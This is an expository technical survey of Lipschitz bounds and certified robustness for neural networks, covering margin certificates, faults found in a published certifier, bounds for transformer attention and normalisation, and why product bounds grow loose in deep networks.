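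Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network whose predictions were certified at a distance of 0.141 for 46.12% of the test images, but whose certified robust accuracy was 35.95%. About one image in ten had a valid certificate for a wrong prediction.

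### Other certificates of the same form

For smooth scores, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives a certificate from the gradient at x and a limit on how quickly the gradient changes nearby. Let b be the length of the gradient of the score difference at x, and let a bound the norm of its matrix of second derivatives near x. A perturbation of length ε then lowers the difference by at most bε + aε²/2. If the difference at x is 4, b = 2 and a = 1, it stays positive up to a distance of 1.46. Using only the fact that the slope is at most 2 + R on a ball of radius R would give at best 1.24. The method does not work for ReLU networks, which have no second derivatives at their kinks.

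Randomised smoothing, the noise technique that RetrievalGuard applies to embeddings, also leads to a margin certificate for almost any classifier. With noise of standard deviation σ, the system records each class's share of the predictions instead of averaging embeddings. Let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's share gives a score with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, however irregular the original classifier is. The difference between two such scores has constant at most 2/σ, so the certified radius is

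(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the two largest shares. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, this is about 0.64. As in RetrievalGuard, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

The argument also applies to inputs that are not vectors, such as text. A natural measure of change in text is the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constants of convolutional text classifiers under this distance.

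The Levenshtein distance has no meaning between the sequences of vectors that the inner layers produce, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a generalisation of it. This distance is the smallest total over all ways of aligning two sequences, where each unmatched vector adds its norm and each matched pair adds the distance between its two vectors. They derive a constant for each layer in terms of this distance and multiply the constants together. For a convolution, the constant is the sum of the norms of the matrices at each position of the kernel. Edits come in whole numbers, so the certified radius is the usual ratio rounded down. For example, a ratio of 2.7 guarantees the prediction against any two edits.

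On AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, their classifier reached a certified robust accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. These figures are modest, but each certificate takes only one run of the network. An earlier method, which handled only replacements, could need tens of thousands of runs for one text.

### When a computed certificate is false

The certified radius has L in the denominator, so an L that is too small gives a radius that is too large. Power iteration can underestimate L if it stops too early. In the two-neuron classifier, W₁ has a spectral norm of 2.303, but power iteration estimated it as 1.414 before the first round and 1.844 after it. The first estimate gives a certified radius of 1.0, which is false because the scores tie at a distance of 0.894. The second gives 0.767, which holds only because the slack in the product bound outweighs the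 error. A nearly exact bound has much less slack to offset such errors.

More rounds reduce the error but don't remove it, and the estimate may never converge to the right value if the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to the most stretched direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore use a formula that computes an upper bound from the last two rounds. With one random start, this bound is guaranteed only about a 20% chance of being valid. They take the largest bound from 128 random starts, which reduces the probability of failure to below one in a trillion. Gram iteration avoids the problem because it approaches the norm from above.

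Estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples is less safe. CLEVER, the sampling method from the opening section, comes from the first of the two papers by Weng and colleagues. In their experiments, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 points from a ball around the input and kept the largest gradient length of the score difference from each batch. By a theorem of extreme value theory, the limiting distribution of such maxima must belong to one of three families. They fitted the family with a finite upper endpoint and used that endpoint as their estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the gap divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

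The method worked on large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, at a time when no proof-based method did. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the lengths of successful attacks, which a valid certified radius can never exceed. For two of the networks, the CLEVER score exceeded the attack length on at most 4% of the images, but for a third, Inception-v3, it did so on up to 25%. The excess was usually small, but each of these scores was still wrong as a guarantee, which the researchers could tell only because they had a shorter successful attack to compare it with.

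Goodfellow's staircase construction showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. He also pointed out that ordinary computer arithmetic can round the tiny gradient of a sigmoid deep in its flat region to zero, which makes the network look perfectly stable. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they meant the method for developers who know what is inside their network. Such a developer can spot a staircase-like step and, when computing gradients, treat it as if it left its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer network with two such steps, one that reduced the number of brightness levels and one that compressed the image. With the runner-up as the target class, the average score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with the first and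 0.115 with the second, so the steps no longer made the network look more robust. This handles staircase-like steps that the developer knows about, but the score is still not a proven lower bound.

### Errors in the software

A program that applies a correct theorem and a sound method of bounding L can still contain errors. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021 alongside a method for training robust networks.

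The first was in its power iteration. Each round should rescale a vector to length 1, but the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, the vector can be shorter than 10⁻⁹ before rescaling. It then stays far too short, and the program underestimates the layer's norm.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. The two factors cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant hardly changed, but the computed constant fell sharply. The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a distance of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. Someone could publish such a network with apparently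 excellent certificates, and users who checked them with the same program would get the same false result.

The second fault was in how the program handled ties. It compares the top score with the highest score each rival could reach, but it excluded from the rivals every class whose score equalled the top score, instead of only the top class. When all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the program certified the prediction at any distance. The input (0.6, −0.3) to the two-neuron classifier produces such a tie, and its correct certified radius is zero. An attacker who knows a network's weights can search for such inputs.

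The third fault was rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers the format can represent at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and again certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and Gram iteration instead of power iteration. To keep the fractions from growing too long, it cuts each matrix entry off after 16 decimal places. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the original matrix is at most the norm of the shortened matrix plus the norm of the part that was lost, so the certifier adds a bound on the lost part. It finds square roots with an ancient method that repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. For √2 and a first guess of 2, this gives 1.5,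 then 1.4167, then 1.41422. The guesses never fall below the true root, so the result is still an upper bound if the certifier stops early.

These precautions loosen the bounds only slightly. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the new program certified 95.74% of the predictions at a distance of 0.3, against 95.76% for the older program on the same network. Attacks showed that the true share was at most 97.46%. The constants had to be computed only once for each network, which took 17 minutes for this one and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying a prediction took about 8 milliseconds.

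The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, but in practice the network rounds at every step. If we can prove that rounding never moves any score by more than some r, the triangle inequality lets us account for it. The exact margin at the original input is at least the computed margin minus 2r, and rounding at the perturbed input can reduce the margin by another 2r. Subtracting 4r from the computed margin before dividing therefore restores the guarantee. For the two-neuron classifier and r = 0.001, the certified radius would shrink only from 0.6141 to 0.6135. Proving a value of r that holds for every input within the radius is the hard part, and Tobler and colleagues leave rounding in the network to future work.

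## Attention and normalisation in transformers

A margin certificate needs a finite Lipschitz bound. The attention and normalisation layers in transformers, the networks used in language models and many image models, may not have one.

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, that represent pieces of text or patches of an image. Its self-attention layers update each token using information from the others. For token x_i, the layer computes a score x_iᵀAx_j for every token x_j, where A combines the learned query and key matrices. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax and returns the weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by a matrix V. Most layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. In masked attention, which text generators use, the average for x_i includes only x_i and earlier tokens.

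### Why attention has no global constant

Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but a dot-product self-attention layer applies it to products of tokens and then multiplies the resulting weights by the tokens again. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that the layer therefore has no Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

An example with three one-coordinate tokens shows that moving a token slightly can move its attention output much farther. Let A = V = 1 and let the tokens be 0, s and −s. The first token's scores are all zero, so each weight is 1/3 and its output is 0. For s = 10, moving the first token to 0.1 changes its scores to 0.01, 1 and −1. The weights become about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and the output becomes 5.76, having moved about 58 times as far as the token. For s = 100, moving the token by 0.01 changes the output by 57.5, a ratio of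 about 5,750.

At zero, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is (2s² + 1)/3, of which 2s²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. The slope grows with the square of s because increasing s makes the layer's weights shift faster and widens the gaps between the tokens it averages. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not prevent this growth. They warn that training may become unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

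### Normalisation layers

Transformers usually normalise tokens before they reach an attention layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, and layer normalisation also adds a learned shift. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the learned parameters then limit the length of the tokens that enter attention. If every factor is 1 and every shift is 0, a token with 768 coordinates has length at most √768, about 27.7.

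Normalisation keeps attention's inputs bounded, but dividing by a standard deviation can greatly increase the distance between tokens. The token (0.001, −0.001) has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001, so layer normalisation sends it to (1, −1). It sends (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 1). The outputs are 1,000 times as far apart as the inputs, and this ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation of each token shrinks to zero.

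Software usually adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. Without the learned factors, the norm of the layer's Jacobian is then at most 1/√(variance + ε), so the Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε. For ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, this is about 316. In a transformer with 24 normalisation layers, these layers alone would contribute a factor of 10⁶⁰ to the product bound. Raising ε to 0.01 lowers the constant to 10, but tokens with low variance then stay much smaller than the rest after normalisation.

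### Bounds on a ball of inputs

If no token is longer than R, attention has a finite local constant. For a sequence of n tokens, Castin and colleagues prove that one head's Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where the distance between two sequences is the Euclidean length of all their differences taken together. The table gives the bound for ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1.

| Largest token length R | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
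|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 139.8 | 279.4 |
| 10 | 3,468 | 6,930 |

For large R, doubling the radius multiplies the bound by about four, because of the same product that makes attention non-Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. Quadrupling the number of tokens doubles the bound. This square-root growth occurs, for example, when every token gives all its weight to the same token and V is the identity. Moving that token by 0.1 then moves all n outputs by 0.1, a total Euclidean distance of 0.1√n. Masked attention has a similar bound with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which makes it about half as large when R is large.

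Castin and colleagues also prove that some inputs make the constant grow like √n, up to a sequence length that is exponential in R². For GPT-2 and BERT, they found that this length is far beyond that of any real text. For longer sequences, Geshkovski and colleagues give a bound that does not depend on n but grows exponentially with R². When ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, their bound is 29.6 at R = 1, which is smaller than the bound above for sequences of 59 tokens or more, but at R = 10 it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹.

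A bound that holds for inputs of any length has theoretical uses even when it is huge. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) use such a bound to prove that a transformer can take only a limited amount of information from a prompt of any length. They note that all existing upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of standard attention require bounded inputs, but consider this a minor restriction because a model has only finitely many possible inputs.

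The norm of an attention layer's Jacobian usually grows more slowly with text length on real text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured this norm in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories. It grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a text 16 times as long had about twice the norm. Under √n growth, the norm would have been four times as large. They did find √n growth on inputs constructed to be difficult, with one token in one place and all the others in another. The trained version of GPT-2 was an exception on real text. Its norm could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors after normalisation.

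### How the attention weights are spread

Castin and colleagues' bound depends on the size of the tokens but not on where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include the weights themselves. Let P be the matrix of attention weights, with one row per token, and let X be the matrix of tokens. They bound the norm of the attention Jacobian at X by

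‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖m),

where m is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian over the rows of P. The first term covers the change in the tokens being averaged, and the second covers the change in the weights.

The gain comes from m, which never exceeds 1/2 and is much smaller when a row's weight is spread evenly or falls almost entirely on one token. Yudin and colleagues prove that the norm of the softmax Jacobian for a row is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the row's largest and second-largest weights. The table compares this with two older bounds: 2p₁(1 − p₁), which Nair used to prove the constant of 1/2, and p₁, which follows from a standard theorem about eigenvalues.

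| Attention weights | Exact norm | p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) | 2p₁(1 − p₁) | p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal over 196 tokens | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.407 | 0.420 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.990 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Yudin and colleagues tested the three bounds on ViT-L, a large image transformer, with photographs from ImageNet. Averaged over all heads, layers and images, the new bound on the softmax Jacobian was 3.5% above the true norm, Nair's was 85% above it, and the largest weight was about 2,000% above it. For the whole attention layer, their bound was considerably tighter than that of Castin and colleagues on 5,000 images of 196 tokens each. It was also tighter on the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model, with about 1,500 tokens per image.

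The new bound is looser in the worst case, because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n. Yudin and colleagues therefore also give a bound that uses only R and n, ‖V‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖). For R = 10, n = 100 tokens and ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, this is 2,010 instead of 3,468.

The bound with P in it applies to the Jacobian at a single input. Certifying a prediction would require the bound's maximum over a whole ball around that input, and P can change quickly inside the ball. Yudin and colleagues use the bound in training, by adding a penalty on each head's largest estimated softmax norm. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an image transformer trained this way had 18.9% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4/255, compared with 13.1% without the penalty. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under a stronger set of attacks limited to half that pixel change,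 accuracy was only 3.6% with the penalty and 2.1% without it.

### Changing the layers

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance, so that tokens further away receive less weight. In the three-token example with s = 10, almost all the weight in the first token's average is then on the first token itself, and moving it by 0.1 moves its output by about 0.1. Distant tokens can still change the average, but their weights shrink exponentially, which more than offsets the effect of their distance. The layer is Lipschitz on all inputs if the query and key matrices are the same. The bound on its Lipschitz constant grows roughly like log n in the ℓ∞ norm and √n log n in the ℓ2 norm.

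The table compares test loss on character-level language modelling with a fixed learning rate, where lower is better. The last row uses attention divided by its own Lipschitz bound, so the scaled attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

| Attention | Loss with 2 layers | Best loss | Layers at best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 8 |
| Distance, shared matrices | 1.168 | 1.008 | 12 |
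| Distance, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.029 | 16 |

The Lipschitz versions needed more layers to reach a similar loss, but they trained stably with up to 18 layers, while dot-product attention failed beyond 10.

Some developers instead limit the scores by normalising the queries and keys, so that their dot products cannot become too large. LipsFormer, a transformer that Qi and colleagues designed in 2023, uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Unless they add a constant ε, both methods can stretch distances without limit near zero, as layer normalisation does. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer's official code sets ε to 0, which may rule out any finite bound. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and their other settings, the first of the three terms in LipsFormer's bound for one attention layer is 390 million times the norm of the key matrix.

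Large and colleagues (2024) stop skip connections from inflating the bound by replacing the sum x + block(x) with a weighted average, (1 − α)x + α·block(x). If every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then by the triangle inequality so does each average, and so does a stack of any number of them. If each block has constant 3, a stack of 24 with α = 1/24 has a bound of (1 + 2/24)²⁴, or about 6.8.

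### Transformers trained under an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues combined several of these changes in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed all normalisation layers, used weighted averages for the skip connections and divided GELU by its largest slope, about 1.129. They also divided the attention scores by the dimension d of the queries and keys instead of the usual √d. If a query and a key each have coordinates with RMS 1, their dot product lies between −d and d, so the new score lies between −1 and 1.

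The norm of a sequence can be defined as the largest RMS among its tokens. In this norm, the factor √n disappears, where n is the number of tokens. If every output copies one token, moving that token by 0.1 moves each output by 0.1, so the largest movement is still 0.1.

To bound attention, they split the change in its output into two parts. One is the change in the values (the tokens after multiplication by V) with the old weights, and the other is the change in the weights. The weights in each row add up to 1, so the first part is no larger than the change in the values. The second is at most the size of the values times the larger of the query and key sizes, times the combined change in queries and keys. Together these give a constant of

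max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values. A perturbation reaches the layer through all three, which can triple its effect, so the network multiplies attention's output by 1/3.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the size of the activations, the vectors that pass between layers. The calculation for the whole network therefore has three steps.

1. Limit the activations. The embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, have size at most 1. Each block can enlarge the activations by at most the product of its weight norms, and the skip connection averages the result with the block's input.
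2. Use these limits to bound the constant of each attention block. The other blocks, known as MLP blocks, consist of two weight matrices with GELU between them, and their bound is the product of the two matrix norms.
3. Start with L = 1 and, at each block, multiply L by 1 − α + αL_block, where L_block is the block's bound.

If all weight norms are at most 1, the activations stay within 1 and L does not grow with depth. In a network with 24 blocks and weight norms of 16, an MLP block has a bound of 256, so it can multiply L by up to 11.6 and the limit on the activations by up to 10.4. An attention block's constant contains a product of two activation sizes, so this growth in the activation limit can make the next attention block's constant about a hundred times larger.

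The published formula wrongly divides the MLP bound by 1.129, even though the rescaled GELU already has Lipschitz constant 1. With twelve MLP blocks, this makes the final bound too small by a factor of at most 4.3, or by about 6% if all weight norms are 1.

Keeping the weight norms small throughout training depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon, which limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate η. By the triangle inequality, an update can then increase a matrix's norm by at most η. Weight decay shrinks the matrix by a fraction λη at each step. The two effects balance at a norm of 1/λ, or 10 for λ = 0.1, so a matrix that starts below this limit never exceeds it. AdamW, a more common optimiser, does not guarantee such a limit.

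They also tested more direct constraints. Spectral normalisation scales the whole matrix down when its largest singular value is too large. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, replaces each singular value σ by σ − aσ³ and then applies σ + aσ³ to the result. With a = 0.1, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while one of 0.5 barely changes. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon achieved lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. In the largest experiments, however, spectral normalisation ran only two rounds of power iteration, and the weight norms exceeded their limit by about 10%.

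A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger standard model, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the larger model may not have been tuned carefully.

The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on web text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

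| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Enforced bound | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Enforced bound | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Enforced bound | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text. The same architecture without weight limits failed to train. The largest activations were measured on a sample of 393,000 tokens, so other inputs could produce larger ones. Still, a maximum of 160 suggests that the network operates far from the worst case its bound allows. The weight limits may also be useful even when the bound is large, since they kept training stable without normalisation layers, and small activations could make it easier to run models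 with less precise arithmetic.

### Certificates for transformers now

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything in practice. Even a margin of 1,000 would give a certified radius of about 10⁻²⁶¹, far below the smallest positive single-precision number, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

The bound of 10 is of limited use for certifying text because it limits the RMS change over all the scores. With about 50,000 possible next tokens, an RMS change of 0.1 allows one score to change by 0.1 × √50,000, or about 22. Replacing a word is also a large perturbation, since it can move the embedding by up to 2 in the RMS norm. Newhouse and colleagues report Lipschitz bounds for their language models but no certified radii.

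Many Lipschitz certificates are therefore for networks without dot-product attention. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified convolutional text classifiers against one or two character edits. For images, Yudin and colleagues cite LipShiFT (2025), a certifiable variant of the vision transformer that replaces attention with simple shifts of the data. Brau and colleagues state that standard feed-forward layers, except attention, are Lipschitz.

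Randomised smoothing can still certify the robustness of a transformer classifier, because it runs the model many times on noisy inputs and doesn't require bounds on the layers.

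## Why the bounds are loose in deep networks

A ReLU network can compute the absolute value |t| exactly, as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Its first weight matrix turns t into the pair (t, −t), and its second adds the two neurons' outputs. Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |t| is 1. Taking the absolute value again changes nothing, so a chain of k copies of this network still computes |t| and still has constant 1, but its product bound is 2^k, which is more than a billion for thirty copies.

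The bound gains a factor of 2 in each copy because it is calculated as if both neurons were on at once, when at most one ever is. Trained networks have other sources of slack. Since the bounds for the layers multiply, even a small excess in each layer grows exponentially with depth. An excess of 10% per layer becomes a factor of about 117 after 50 layers.

### Layers that stretch different directions

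The product bound is exact only when the layers' worst cases coincide, which almost never happens in a network with random weights. Take a large n by n matrix whose entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Its norm is about 2, but multiplying a typical vector by the matrix barely changes the vector's length. The direction that the next random matrix stretches most is unrelated to the direction of the first matrix's longest output.

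According to random matrix theory, the product of L such matrices has a norm of about √((L+1)^(L+1)/L^L), while the product of their norms is about 2^L.

| Number of matrices | Product of the norms | Norm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.34 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.46 |

*An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) compares the same two quantities for other widths and weight sizes. If every hidden layer has n neurons and the weights have standard deviation σ, each added layer multiplies the estimated product bound by 2σ√n and the estimated norm of the product by σ√n, so the ratio between the two estimates doubles with every layer. Zhou and Schoellig proved the first estimate and left the second as a conjecture, though both were close to the values they computed from sampled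 weights.

The norm of the product of the weight matrices is the Lipschitz constant of the network without its activation functions. Zhou and Schoellig also treat it as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the full network, which is not true in general. For example, the pair of ReLU neurons in the section on activation functions has weights 1,000 and −1,000, whose product has absolute value one million, but the pair's output never changes.

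ReLU can align neighbouring layers better, but only to a limited extent. Scaman and Virmaux consider two random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, whose inner product is close to zero because its positive and negative terms cancel. At best, ReLU deletes exactly the coordinates that contribute negative terms, and the remaining terms add up to about 1/π, or 0.32.

If each matrix has one singular value far larger than the rest, the product bound is larger than necessary by a factor of about π for every activation layer. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the total factor is π⁴, or about 97. Real layers have several large singular values, and training may make their directions related, so Scaman and Virmaux regard this factor as the most that correcting for misalignment could remove.

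### Neurons that are off

The product bound uses the full norm of every weight matrix, as if all the neurons were on. Switching a neuron off deletes its row. Deleting a fixed half of the rows from one of the random matrices above reduces its norm from about 2 to about 1 + √½, or 1.71. Over ten layers, this reduces the product of the norms from 1,024 to about 210.

To use this, an analyst has to know which activation patterns can occur, and that depends on the values that earlier layers can produce. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a construction of the following kind. Let u be the output of some neuron, and let later neurons compute

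z = 1,000,000 · ReLU(1 − ReLU(u − 2)).

When u is below 2, z is one million, and when u is above 3, z is zero. Between 2 and 3, z falls with a slope of one million. This part of the network is constant if no input can bring u above 2, but the Lipschitz constant may be very large if some input can. The weights that compute z are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only those weights can distinguish them.

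Fewer activation patterns are possible when the input can move only a little. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, delete the weight-matrix rows for neurons that a perturbation of a given size cannot switch on, and compute the norm of what remains. In tests on three image networks, including AlexNet, the result was well below the product bound for small perturbations around an image. It approached that bound as the perturbations grew, because more neurons could switch on.

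### Biases

Biases do not appear in the product bound, but they can change the true constant because they set where along the input each neuron is steep. Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound can therefore be far too large even for a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output. The table shows their constructions with 100 hidden neurons. Every input weight is 1 and every output weight is 1 or −1, so both weight matrices have norm 10 and the product bound is always 100.

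| Activation | Output weights | Biases | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | alternately −1 and 1 | all 1 | 0 |
| ReLU | alternately −1 and 1 | alternately 1 and −1 | 50 |
| tanh | alternately 1 and −1 | all 0 | 0 |
| tanh | alternately 1 and −1 | alternately 0 and 1 | at least 29 |
| Sine | all 1 | alternately 0 and π | 0 |
| Sine | all 1 | all 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the neurons form 50 pairs that cancel everywhere. In the second row, the two neurons in each pair switch on at different inputs. Between −1 and 1, only one neuron in each pair is on, and the slopes of these 50 neurons add up to −50. Above 1, both are on and they cancel again.

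This kind of error can occur only when a second weight matrix combines the neurons. For a single square matrix followed by an activation, Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for almost every choice of weights and biases, because some input puts all the neurons at their steepest points at once. Real networks have many layers, so the errors can multiply. The semidefinite methods that use slope restriction also ignore biases, so each gives the same bound for the first two rows of the table.

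Biases can account for an unlimited excess in these artificial networks, but they may not account for much of the excess in trained networks.

### Rescaling neurons

For any positive number λ, ReLU(λt) = λ ReLU(t). We can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and multiply its outgoing weights by λ without changing the function the network computes. This rescaling usually changes the product bound, though. Kuang and colleagues use this to prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

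The two-neuron classifier from earlier sections has a product bound of 4.606. Rescaling its first neuron leaves the scores unchanged for every input but can make the bound much larger. With λ = 10, the norm of the first matrix falls from 2.303 to 1.416, but the norm of the second rises from 2 to 14.21, so the bound becomes 20.1. With λ = 1,000, the bound is about 2,000.

Rescaling can also lower a bound. For the two-neuron classifier, the lowest value is 4.243, at λ = √2. The true constant for the pair of scores is √10, or about 3.162, so the best rescaling removes only about a quarter of the bound's excess over the true constant.

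Kuang and colleagues tested how much rescaling matters in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which they trained on MNIST to 97% test accuracy. They then used an optimiser to search for the scale factors that gave the lowest product bound. The table compares the resulting bound with the bound from ECLipsE, one of the semidefinite methods.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
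| Product bound | 26.78 | not stated |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling lowered the bound by 18%, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. Kuang and colleagues report that the two methods barely differ in some other cases, such as networks trained with an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight. Ordinary training had evidently left the neurons' scales only moderately out of balance, although the theorem allows an imbalance of any size.

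### Movements that point in different directions

The triangle inequality gives the exact length of a sum of vectors only if they all point the same way. A hundred unit vectors can have a sum of length 100, but if their directions are random, the sum has a length of about 10. This is because the squared length of the sum is 100 plus the inner products of all the different pairs, which average zero. In general, the sum of n random unit vectors has length about √n, while the triangle inequality gives a bound of n.

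The same difference affects networks with skip connections. A block x + g(x) reaches its bound of 1 + L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g, only if the branch g moves the output in the same direction as the skip connection. If the two movements are always at right angles, the block stretches distances by at most √(1 + L²). For twelve blocks with L = 1, the overall bound is then 64 instead of 4,096. If we multiply each branch by 1/12, as in the section on adding bounds, the overall bound is 1.04 instead of 2.61.

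The vectors being added in a trained network are not guaranteed to be at right angles, so these smaller numbers are not valid bounds. They indicate how loose the triangle inequality may be.

### Inputs that never occur

A global Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, including lists of numbers that are not images. Suppose a pixel's brightness t always lies between 0 and 1, and a network computes t + 100 · ReLU(t − 2). For every real image, the network returns t, so its Lipschitz constant on real images is 1. Its global constant is 101 because its slope is 101 above t = 2, which no image reaches.

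Whether trained networks have such steep regions far from their data is hard to find out, because a space with thousands of dimensions is too large to search. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, began with a network that had only two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and that learned to separate 45 points into three classes.

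The product bound was 389.1, but the largest Jacobian norm at the training points was only 135.8. A search over a million points covering the whole area around the data raised that maximum to 144.2, and an area twice as wide contained nothing steeper. The steepest slopes lay along the boundaries between the classes, which run close to the training points, so the training points alone gave nearly the correct maximum.

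For larger networks, the researchers could only test inputs near the data. They perturbed the training images of six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by up to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm to cause errors, and the largest Jacobian norm changed by at most 6%. For ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at these mixtures were higher than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high.

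Unusual inputs near the data therefore seem to explain little of the excess. Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates (see the section on certified predictions) are consistent with this, since the local constant was only slightly smaller than the global one. Neither result rules out steep regions further from the data, because a sample can miss them, as Goodfellow's staircase shows.

### How large the gap is

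When a network has only two inputs, a fine grid search finds its true Lipschitz constant almost exactly. Scaman and Virmaux used this to measure how far the bounds exceed the true constant. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer to reproduce a smooth random function at 15,000 points.

| Layers | Product bound | Grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.10 | 19 |
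| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant hardly changed between four and seven layers, while the bound grew ninefold. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the bound was 4.5 million and the largest slope found was 107.8. A grid search was impossible for this network, and the method used instead had underestimated the constant in the smaller networks, so the true ratio of bound to constant may be well below 42,000. The researchers computed a bound of 36 million for AlexNet and thought it was probably far too high, but they left the true value as an open question.

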